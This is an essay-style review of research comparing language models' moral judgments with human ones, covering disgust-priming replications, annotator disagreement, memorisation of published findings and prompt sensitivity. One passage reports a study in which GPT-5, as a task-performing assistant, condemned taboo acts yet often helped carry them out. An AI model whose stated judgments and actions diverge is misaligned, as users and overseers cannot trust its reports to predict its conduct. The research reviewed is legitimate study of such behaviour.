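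According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *New publication*, researchers should, on a conservative reading, double the standard errors and confidence intervals in published work. For bitters against water, that would widen the interval from between −0.06 and 0.26 to between −0.22 and 0.42, which is almost the same as the narrower of the two prediction intervals for disgust. Doubling makes sense when drawing a conclusion about disgust in general from a single design, but it would be excessive for someone who only wants to know how drinking Swedish Bitters affects people's judgments of those six stories.

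The finding about populations is the most disputed. In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua object that estimates of how much populations differ depend on which populations were sampled. In their *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues accept that most of the samples came from WEIRD countries and that their low estimate might not hold elsewhere, but they doubt the critics' own estimates of the differences. Many Labs 2 supports Holzmeister and colleagues, since it included less WEIRD samples and still found little variation. But the people who were willing to join a psychology study, even though they came from 36 countries, may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

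These projects also measured the effects of experimental changes, not how acceptable people find an act. Two countries could differ greatly in how they judge eating a dead dog, even if a bad smell affected their judgments in the same way. The results are therefore a more reliable baseline for comparing a model's shift with a human shift than for comparing the ratings themselves.

### An average can hide disagreement

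A mean rating of 4 out of 7 might come from a group in which everyone chose 4, or from one in which half chose 1 and half chose 7. A model that answers 4 matches the mean in both cases, but in the second nobody chose 4. Similarly, if an emotion raises half of people's ratings by a point and lowers the other half's by a point, the average shift is zero even though everyone's rating changed.

This matters for Saim and Jiang because the average of four people's judgments is least informative when people disagree, as they do about the study's contested situations. These situations come from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

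Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the disagreement in their human baseline. They collected posts and verdicts from the same forum and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts, then kept only those that the model no longer recognised as coming from there. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. They asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, and measured

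$$\Delta = \left| P_{\text{human}} - P_{\text{model}} \right|,$$

the difference between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

The best single models, all from OpenAI, differed from people by 0.25 on average. The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, the OpenAI models' difference rose to about 0.34. In such cases even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

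Some of that increase is built into the measure. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a difference of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. Sampling error also adds to the difference, by an average of about 0.10 if people and model are both evenly split and each side gives 32 verdicts. Two groups of 32 people would differ by that much, so 0.10 is a fairer target for a model than zero, though a difference of 0.34 is still far above it.

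People also gave more varied reasons than models did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) tested models on 500 items based on ETHICS and found that they often agreed with the majority of human annotators on the verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promises and excuses. Models can therefore match people's majority verdicts and still differ from them in their reasons and range of opinion.

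Disagreement can also mean that some annotators made mistakes. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) took this view of more than 250,000 annotations in which nearly 700 people marked the moral concerns a text expressed. Agreement varied greatly between collections. On whether a text was about care or harm, the adjusted agreement score was 0.71 for tweets and 0.33 for news. Those scores correspond to raw agreement of roughly 86% and 67%, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

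Instead of taking a majority vote, Skorski and Landowska estimated how reliable each annotator was and calculated the probability of each label from that. Suppose that 20% of texts express a certain concern, and that annotators notice it half the time and report it in 10% of the texts that lack it. One annotator out of three reports the concern. The odds that it is present are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^2 \approx 0.39,$$

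which is a probability of 28%. A majority vote would have recorded a plain "no" and lost this uncertainty.

By this standard, three language models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral concerns on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). The rankings are less impressive for the Reddit comments, which had only six human coders.

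The method assumes that each text has one correct label. This is reasonable when annotators judge whether a post mentions loyalty, which is largely a question of reading, but much less so when they judge whether buying a purebred puppy is acceptable. If a minority of annotators holds a different moral view, a model of this kind will treat them as unreliable and give their answers less weight. Before pooling people's moral ratings, an evaluator has to decide whether to remove the differences as errors or keep them as opinions.

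### A model's repeated answers are not a crowd

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because most language models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Asking one model the same question 100 times measures the spread of that model's answers, much as asking one undecided person 100 times would, so the answers should not be counted as 100 participants. More repetitions make the estimate for that model more precise but add no information about other models.

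Repeated answers from a model also lack the consistency across stories found in people. A person who judges one story harshly tends to judge the next one harshly too, but if the model answers each question in a separate conversation, its seventh answer to one is unrelated to its seventh answer to another. Suppose the model's answers to each story vary as much as people's, so that comparing them one story at a time shows no difference in spread. If lasting differences between people account for 14% of the variation in their answers, as in the bitter-drink data, people's average ratings over 100 stories would still be spread about four times as widely as the averages from different runs of the model.

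Telling the model to play different people might supply the missing variation. Russo and colleagues tried this by giving the models ages and genders drawn from those forum users had stated, and in another version they added political leanings inferred from users' activity. Neither version matched people's verdicts better than the plain OpenAI models did. Pooling verdicts from different models worked best but still left an average difference of 0.22.

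Prompt wording is another source of variation, and it has no close equivalent among differences between people. Saim and Jiang's averages have margins of error below 0.07 because they cover thousands of situations, but those margins apply only to the prompt they used. If rewording the prompt typically changed a model's average shift by 0.3 points, the margin of error for prompts in general would be about 0.6 points, and adding more situations would not reduce it. The standard error formula would need a separate term for prompts, and a study with one prompt would have a sample size of one for that term.

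Claims about language models in general need a sample of models, too. The average negative shift across Saim and Jiang's seven models is −0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to +0.09 if the models are treated as the sample. The difference between the four annotators and the seven models is 0.57 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 1.27. The evidence is a little stronger for the gap between positive and negative emotions, which is 0.94 points larger in the models than in the annotators, with an interval from almost zero to 1.88. These calculations overstate the precision of the results because they treat the models as independent, while models from the same company share much of their training.

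## Do models reproduce how people behave, or what has been published about them?

Models reproduce many published findings about people, but matching a published finding is weak evidence that a model judges as people do. In one large test, three models reproduced about three-quarters of the main effects from published experiments. They exaggerated those effects, and they usually showed an effect even where the human participants had shown none. Some matches appear only when the prompt names the famous experiment, while others also appear with new material.

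### What a match is worth

If a model judges theft more harshly after a passage about rotting food, it may be responding to disgust as people do, or it may only be continuing a pattern in its training text. That text probably included papers, textbooks and news stories reporting that disgust makes people harsher. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out that language models tend to reproduce the patterns that recur most in their training data. Reports of the hypnosis experiment have had two decades to accumulate in such text, while the failed replications of other disgust experiments are more recent and probably less famous.

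If an effect is real, a match can't separate the two explanations. A model that judges as people do might show the effect 90% of the time, and a model that repeats the literature 95% of the time. If people do not show the effect, the first kind of model might still produce it 5% of the time by chance, while the second would produce it as often as before. A match then favours repetition by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19 \text{ to } 1.$$

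These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out other causes, such as how a company trains its chatbot. But it shows why findings that failed to replicate are useful for testing models. In those cases, how people behave differs from what has been published about them.

### Repeating published experiments with models

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for running human experiments on models: to test whether models can stand in for human participants, and to learn about the models. If a model exaggerates a human effect, that is a problem for using it as a stand-in, but researchers studying the model can report it as an ordinary finding.

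In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the influence of a single factor), but only 46% to 63% of the interactions (where one factor changes the influence of another). Success rates were lower in studies about race, gender and ethics.

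The models' effects, measured in Fisher's Z (a transformed correlation), were two to three times as large as people's. On d, the scale used for the disgust experiments, a human effect of 0.2 would correspond to a model effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

Where the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest that models may give less noisy data, which could reveal real effects that are hidden by noise in human data, but they also warn of overestimation. In either case, an evaluator who tests a model against a human null result should expect the model not to match it. A significant effect of disgust in a model may therefore be weak evidence about disgust, since these models responded to most things that experimenters varied.

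Part of the exaggeration arises because a model's answers vary so little that a trivial difference can produce an enormous d. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, repeated 14 studies from Many Labs 2 with four models at several temperature settings. At the two lowest temperatures they found 12 effects larger than 4, one of them 21.6. No effect exceeded 2 in either Many Labs 2 or the original studies.

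Newer tests give less support for using models as stand-ins for people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreates published experiments for models and scores agreement on conclusions separately from agreement on effect sizes. GPT-5 Nano had one of the better scores for effect size and one of the worst for conclusions. No model tested performed satisfactorily overall, and models tended either to match a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. A later version with 12 studies, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), again reports that agreement on conclusions tends to be either very high or very low, and that agreement on effect size is limited.

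Memory of published findings cannot explain all of the models' successes. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in both unpublished and published studies, often better than human experts. So models have learned something general about people, but they may have learned less about morality. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used models to predict the results of 276 economic field experiments. The models were right 78% of the time but had particular difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

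### The same dilemmas for people and models

An evaluator can avoid relying on a published effect by giving people and models the same new questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

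People tend to prefer doing nothing over acting, which is called omission bias. In the first group of dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, endorsing inaction more often whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. In the second group, the models were more altruistic than people.

A question such as "Should she report her employer?" can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no", because "no" also means doing nothing. So in a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues compared logically equivalent wordings. Suppose a model says yes to reporting 30% of the time, and says no to keeping silent 70% of the time. Both answers favour reporting, so its average support for acting is

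$$\frac{30\% + 70\%}{2} = 50\%,$$

which is no omission bias at all. But it says "no" 70% of the time to both questions. In the actual study, the omission bias remained after the rewording, and most models also leaned towards "no". People did not. A third study found both biases again with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

The models' altruism may partly reflect the same preference for inaction. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, so their extra altruism probably came from cases where helping meant doing nothing.

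A fourth study looked for the source of the biases. Companies first train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it to behave as a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version without fine-tuning did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. If the chatbot had picked up omission bias from psychology papers, the bias should already have been present before fine-tuning. So a model can show a familiar human bias for reasons unrelated to human psychology or published research on it, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

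The design has clear advantages over Saim and Jiang's because it used hundreds of people instead of four and varied the wording to check what the answers meant. But the models date from 2024, and whether a bias that people share counts as a fault is a separate issue.

### Naming the experiment

The most direct way to test for memory is to vary whether a model can recognise the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave models classic psychology tasks, either naming the experiment in the prompt or presenting it as a routine task. Bose used both the textbook form of each task and a version with invented content, such as strings of symbols instead of lines.

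One task was Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. The framing effect is the tendency to prefer a sure outcome when the options describe gains and a gamble when they describe losses. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been put into it. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, a larger version of the GPT-OSS-20B model that Saim and Jiang tested. The rows for the framing and sunk-cost effects give differences in percentage points.

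| Effect | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 39% | about 37% |
| Framing | 2 | 62 | 79 | about 50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

An evaluator who used only the named versions would have concluded that the model conforms and responds to framing. Many of the conforming answers gave the correct length and then switched to the group's answer.

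Llama 3.3 70B seems to show the clearest recall of a specific experiment. When a prompt named the Asch experiment and also told the model to value group harmony, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook task and 4% on the invented one. But it also made more mistakes on the invented task when answering alone, which complicates the comparison. The name may also work as an instruction rather than a reminder, because "conformity experiment" implies that the model should conform. Bose suggests separating these explanations by giving a task the wrong name, but has not yet done so.

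None of these tasks concerns emotion and moral judgment, but they give another reason to worry about Saim and Jiang's prompt, because its instructions nearly named the effect.

### A crash that was not in the training data

Earlier studies had found that people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this finding on people and language models with a new story, which was unlikely to be in the models' training text. In the story, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. In November 2023 they collected answers from 259 Chinese participants, and from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 117 separate chats for each version of the story. The table gives the ratings of the driverless car minus those of the human driver, each on a scale of 1 to 10.

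| Question | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 1.49 points (d = 0.59) | 2.92 (d = 3.05) | 1.03 (d = 1.31) |
| Causing the death | 0.74 (d = 0.30) | 1.44 (d = 1.13) | 0.72 (d = 0.59) |
| Negative feeling | −0.05 (d = −0.02) | 0.39 (d = 0.36) | Mostly refused |

People and both models blamed the machine more in a new story, so the models were not simply repeating answers to a known one. In the first of the paper's three studies, GPT-3.5 had shown no such bias on a published scenario, although memorised answers would have produced it. But a model that had learned the general claim "people blame machines more" from the literature could still apply it to any new crash.

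The row on negative feelings may be an example of this. In the published study that Chu and colleagues had repeated earlier, people reported worse feelings about the machine's crash (d = 0.42). GPT-4 did too, but the new participants did not. In this one comparison, GPT-4's answers were closer to the published result than to those of people answering the same question. The difference could be chance, and the participants were Chinese while the models read the story in English.

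Reporting only d would exaggerate the models' bias. GPT-3.5's answers about who caused the death shifted by almost exactly as many points as people's did, but its d was twice as large. GPT-4's shift in blame was about twice the human shift in points and about five times as large in d.

### Changes that matter and changes that do not

A model that understands a moral question should answer based on the question's meaning, not its presentation. Older models often changed their answers when only the presentation changed, and kept them when the meaning changed.

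Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning of 30 acts on which an earlier study had found close agreement between people and GPT-3.5. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". The instructions warned both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not errors. On a scale from −4 to +4, the average human rating of the beard example rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

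The rewording changed the 374 participants' ratings by an average of 2.20 points. It changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlation between people and models fell from at least 0.97 on the original acts to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Some of that fall is expected, because people's average ratings varied less across the reworded acts, which tends to lower any correlation. The small changes in the models' ratings are better evidence than the lower correlations that these models responded to familiar phrases rather than to what the sentences meant.

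A model's agreement with people can depend on how the answer options are labelled. The Moral Machine experiment asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 2 7B in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed.

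This happened because the model chose largely by label and the program that wrote the scenarios had not balanced the options. The choice that spared more people appeared as Case 1 about three times in four, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favor saving more people. Oh and Demberg balanced the options and found that larger models still showed some preferences, but these often depended on the prompt. They put the same choices to Llama 3.1 70B in 16 formats that differed only in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The model gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.61% of the choices.

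That figure sounds worse than it is, because even if each of 16 answers independently had a 90% chance of matching the model's usual choice, all 16 would match only about 19% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was also more consistent on some questions than on others. In scenarios that differed in only one respect, changing the prompt altered an average of 16% of its choices between humans and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, and 59% between young and old, although people have clear preferences on all three.

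Later work repeats such checks more carefully and with longer, everyday dilemmas. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers audited 100 rewritten dilemmas and agreed that every one kept its central conflict. Without such an audit, a researcher might mistake a model's sensible response to a changed story for instability.

Adding an emotional detail can also have a very large effect. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares people and models on 20 scenarios, including one about banning a controversial user from social media. Adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" to that scenario completely reversed the preferences of some GPT-4 and Claude models. Some response to this detail is reasonable because it describes a harm, which makes it morally relevant, unlike a change of label.

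### Newer models and familiar taboos

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 with harmless taboo acts like the one in Haidt's story about the brother and sister. The models' judgments resembled people's but were slightly more lenient. Their ratings of how much an act "bothered" them predicted their verdicts better than their ratings of how harmful it was, as Haidt's theory predicts for people.

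When a model matches people's responses to stories about a family that eats its dead dog, the result is impressive as imitation but weak evidence of human-like judgment. These stories are among the best-known materials in moral psychology, and accounts of them usually explain that people react from feeling rather than from concern about harm. A model could learn both the verdicts and this pattern of reaction from such accounts.

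The paper's second study is harder to explain as imitation. GPT-5, acting as an assistant that could carry out tasks, consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the intent was openly malicious. People may also help with things they disapprove of, but the study had no human group facing the same requests, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 does this more often than people do.

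A model can closely match people's verdicts yet interpret the situation differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) finds that models broadly reproduced selected patterns in people's judgments of someone who discloses information, but judged the disclosure more prosocial and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly associated with judgments of moral character than they were in people. These differences matter for scenarios that describe an actor's emotion, because people seem to treat the emotion as a clue to motives.

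### Can a model tell which findings will replicate?

If models only repeated the literature, they would reproduce false findings as readily as true ones. Saynova and colleagues tested this with their 14 studies, of which nine had replicated in people and five had not. They had each model answer as a participant, 1,000 times in each condition of a study, instead of asking it to predict the result. They then checked whether its answers showed the original effect.

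Their abstract reports an F1 score of up to 77%, for a small model called Mistral 7B. F1 combines precision, the share of effects found by the model that were real, with recall, the share of real effects that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

At the setting that produced that score, Mistral gave usable answers for 11 studies. It reproduced five of the seven findings that had replicated and one of the four that had not. This is better than indiscriminate copying, but with so few studies, a split at least this good would occur by chance about one time in five. The F1 score is also less impressive than it looks, because predicting that all 11 findings would replicate would score 78%.

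Mistral's one false positive was on a study about disgust. The original study found that easily disgusted people were more likely to think that a director had intentionally encouraged gay kissing. Many Labs 2 found no significant effect in a large human sample. GPT-4o, at the only temperature where it gave usable answers, showed the published effect clearly (d = 0.46), Llama 3 8B showed a small one (d = 0.15), and Qwen 2 7B showed the reverse. The finding is about a lasting sensitivity to disgust, not an incidental feeling of disgust.

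Researchers have since used newer models to check other people's studies. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), agents gather the data, run the analysis and interpret the result. GPT-5 scored 91 on interpretation, compared with 82 for GPT-4o. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had models reanalyse the original data from 180 published studies. They concluded that models can help to screen findings but not replace expert judgment. Their test shows whether the published numbers follow from the data. A finding can pass it and still fail to replicate with new participants, because reanalysing the same data reproduces any fluke in them.

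## When is a difference from people a fault in the model?

A difference from people is a fault if the model is meant to behave as people do. If it is meant to advise people or to judge cases consistently, the difference may be a fault, an improvement or neither, and evidence about people cannot settle which.

### Four cases and three aims

If an evaluator puts a paragraph about a blocked drain before an unrelated story about shoplifting, the paragraph may lead only people, only the model, both or neither to judge the shoplifter more harshly. The table gives a verdict on the model in each of these four cases, assuming that the drain has no bearing on the shoplifting.

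| People | Model | Aim: simulate people | Aim: advise people | Aim: judge consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Shifts | Correct, if the shifts are similar in size | Fault if the advice changes | Fault |
| Shift | Does not shift | Fault | Usually an advantage | Correct |
| Do not shift | Shifts | Fault | Fault if the advice changes | Fault |
| Do not shift | Does not shift | Correct | Correct | Correct |

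The human result determines whether a difference is a fault only when the model is meant to simulate people. It is irrelevant to whether a model judges consistently. It matters indirectly when the model gives advice, because advice often depends on how other people will react. A model that helps someone apologise to a neighbour may need to predict that the neighbour will be harsher in a bad mood, but it should not become harsher itself.

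One model may not serve all of these aims well. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and the version its developer had fine-tuned to suit users. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base models predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. The fine-tuned models did better on one-off textbook games and lotteries, where people are more likely to choose as theory recommends. None of these tasks tested moral judgment, but the results suggest that making a model more useful can make it worse at imitating people.

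### One result, two verdicts

Shaw and colleagues' Qwen3-4B was more likely to call everyday acts wrong after an unrelated unpleasant narrative, such as a description of a foul smell. In 2008, Schnall and her coauthors found a similar pattern in people exposed to a foul-smelling spray. On a scale where lower numbers mean stronger condemnation, *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (May 2014) gives their average ratings as 3.75 out of 7 without the spray, 3.15 with a little of it and 3.18 with a lot. If the 2008 experiment is the reference finding, Qwen3-4B simulates people well, at least in the direction of the shift.

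Qwen3-4B moves from the first row of the table to the third when its answers are compared with the larger experiments that followed. Only the evidence about people has changed, but the model's answers now count as a failure of simulation. If the aim is consistent judgment, those answers were already a fault under the earlier evidence.

Shaw and colleagues describe their results both as mirroring human psychology and as a sign that models' moral judgments are unstable. Both descriptions can be true if people's judgments are unstable in the same way. If people's judgments are not, the results are still a sign of instability in the models, but they do not mirror human psychology.

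### Matching people

Researchers who treat a difference from people as a fault seldom argue for that standard. Saim and Jiang infer an "alignment gap" from their four annotators' ratings without explaining why a model should respond to emotion as those people did. They are not unusual, since *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments.

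Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, give a reason to judge models against people, though they prefer a different method. Nobody has an answer key for morality, so human judgment is the best proxy available. It is a fairly good one because most people are competent moral reasoners, particularly when a case is clear.

In unclear cases, Russo and colleagues want models to reflect the range of values people bring to a dilemma. They developed a way to prompt a model to consider more of those values, which substantially reduced the gap between models and people.

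The argument from proxies is weakest where there is reason to think people are unreliable. If nearly everyone condemns theft, that is some evidence that theft is wrong, but if people condemn it more strongly beside an overflowing bin, the increase is evidence about how the bin affects their judgment. An evaluator who trusts human judgment because it usually responds to what matters has no reason to want a model to copy it where it responds to something irrelevant.

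Some of the "people" in online surveys may also be language models. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on recruitment platforms may be compromised, and evidence that contamination of 3% to 7% can be enough to distort a result. The highest estimates seem unlikely to apply to every survey, and an evaluator can avoid the problem by testing people in person. But an evaluator who uses an online baseline without such precautions may partly be comparing models with other models.

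### Matching experts

A model that gives good moral advice could also get worse if it were made to match the average person. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues, from impression rather than measurement, that the best models already give more sensible answers to moral questions than most people would. Dillion and colleagues collected data and found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper column The Ethicist.

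Marcus, a critic quoted in Scientific American, called it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers' casual judgments are more reliable than Appiah's. If Marcus is right, the ratings show which advice people like but are weak evidence of which advice is better. The two standards conflict here because the crowd preferred the model's advice to the expert's.

Some evaluators therefore use experts to set the standard. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote criteria for good moral reasoning (23,018 of them, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*). *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice when information is missing. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes that paper's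 standard of comparison as an ethicist baseline.

The main advantage of this approach is that experts can assess a model's reasons as well as its verdict. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them for appropriate reasons. They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence matters before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs for transplant, because it is probably the best sign that the model will keep performing well at scale.

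Experts disagree, often about the cases where an evaluator most needs an answer. A utilitarian and a Kantian may list the same considerations in the footbridge case and reach opposite verdicts. An evaluator can use criteria that accept both arguments to identify careless reasoning, but not to decide which verdict a model should give. Scoring the reasons also has limits because, as Machidon warns, a model's stated reasons are not direct evidence of how it reached its judgment.

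### Ignoring what is irrelevant

The best argument for testing whether a model ignores irrelevant features is that the evaluator does not have to know the right verdict, only that it should be the same with or without the feature. For example, two people who disagree about whether buying a purebred puppy is wrong can still agree that a picnic described in an earlier paragraph is irrelevant.

Kilov and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark called MORPH-1K. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and made noisy versions of each by adding irrelevant details, one of Shaw and colleagues' narratives, or an unrelated chat history. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of every version. A separate model then converted the features into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a program could compare them. The score is roughly

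$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j),$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the features from one version and the $b_j$ are those from the other. The cosine is close to 1 if two features have nearly the same meaning. Each feature is thus paired with its closest match, and the score is the average over all pairs.

The models' mean scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to that lower level under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the noise often changed how many features the eight models listed but left the moral content stable.

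That conclusion may be too optimistic, because the score changes little when a model adds a single new consideration. If nine features have matches at 0.88 and the tenth has a best match of only 0.60, the score is still 0.85. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could be too coarse to register some moral changes. The test also covers only the features a model lists, not its verdict. A model could list the same broken promise both times and still give a harsher verdict after reading about a foul smell. The results therefore do not contradict those of Shaw and colleagues, who measured verdicts and mostly tested much smaller models.

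This standard also depends on human judgment, though less than the others do. Someone has to decide what is irrelevant. Two experts who checked 30 of the cases with added details agreed almost completely, but it would be harder to agree on whether a narrator's sadness is irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues also rely on earlier comparisons with people as evidence that models do well on the cases without noise. Without that evidence, a model could pass by giving the same vague answer to every case.

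### Would disgust discredit a moral judgment?

Philosophers made a similar argument about people. If disgust can make an act seem wrong, perhaps we should trust our moral judgments less. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that moral beliefs need independent confirmation because emotions can distort them. Joshua Greene used the disgust experiments to argue against intuitions that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do.

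May replied in 2014 that the experiments, even taken at face value, were too weak to support such arguments. Disgust had changed how severely people judged an act but not, on average, whether they judged it wrong. In the first hypnosis experiment, the average rating for bribery was about 79 out of 100 without the disgust word and 91 with it, so if bribery is wrong, both groups reached the correct verdict. May also cites an experiment in which people judged a story less harshly when it was easier to read than the previous ones (7.54 out of 10) than when it was suddenly harder to read (8.70). Disgust might therefore affect moral judgment only about as much as ease of reading does.

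*The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May, 2018) compares incidental disgust to fatigue, which might make a judgment slightly harsher but reveals little about how people normally tell right from wrong. May argues that the failed replications strengthen this case. On this view, disgust's effect is a performance error, a lapse in using an ability rather than part of the ability itself, so someone who wanted a model to have human moral competence would have no reason to reproduce it.

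Kelly, in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, reaches a stronger conclusion on different grounds. Kelly argues that we should discount a judgment to the extent that it comes from a psychological mechanism we know to be problematic, and that disgust is such a mechanism. Disgust evolved to protect people from poison and disease, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, so it produces many false alarms. What triggers it also varies between people and cultures. Kelly allows that a judgment accompanied by disgust may be justified, but denies that the disgust justifies it. Inferring that an act is immoral because it is disgusting is therefore a mistake, however common the inference is.

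Kelly admits to having no general definition of "problematic", and critics can object to this. Plakias, in *The response model of moral disgust* (2018), notes that disgust has led people to do terrible things, but so have anger, guilt and moral conviction. Some writers, such as Leon Kass, go further and defend disgust as a guide. Kass thinks it can express wisdom that people cannot put into words. Plakias takes neither side. She argues that disgust is mainly a response to a judgment that someone has broken a norm, and that showing it signals to others not to imitate the behaviour.

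Plakias also distinguishes emotions with an unrelated cause from emotions about the offence itself, which the experiments can seem to combine. If baseball fans judge a stranger's offence more harshly because their team lost, that is unreasonable, but it does not show that anger at the offence itself would be a bad reason for condemning it. Similarly, experiments with foul smells cannot show whether disgust at cruelty ever supports a moral judgment.

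May, Kelly and Plakias disagree about how much disgust affects people and what it is for, but none of them thinks that an unrelated smell is a good reason to condemn someone. Even if the 2008 experiments had replicated fully, they would have shown a human bias, which only a model meant to simulate people should copy.

Plakias and May would not worry much about a slight change in severity, which is reasonable for an adviser that only labels an act right or wrong. Such a change matters more when a system acts on a threshold. If a moderation system removes every post that a model rates below 3, a shift of −0.3 in the ratings makes it also remove posts that would have been rated between 3.0 and 3.3.

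### Feelings that should count

To tell whether a feeling is relevant to a judgment, we can ask whether the judge could offer it as a reason. Other people can understand "I blamed her less because she was sorry" even if they disagree, because remorse, like Tina's smile after the coffee spill, is evidence about the person being judged. Someone who says "I blamed her more because my office smelled" is admitting a mistake, since the smell is not evidence about her.

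The judge's own feelings can help in a more limited way. In May's example, an employee spits into the boss's coffee. Disgust may draw an onlooker's attention to the risk of illness, but then the risk is what makes the act worse, and someone who noticed the risk without feeling disgusted would have the same reason to object.

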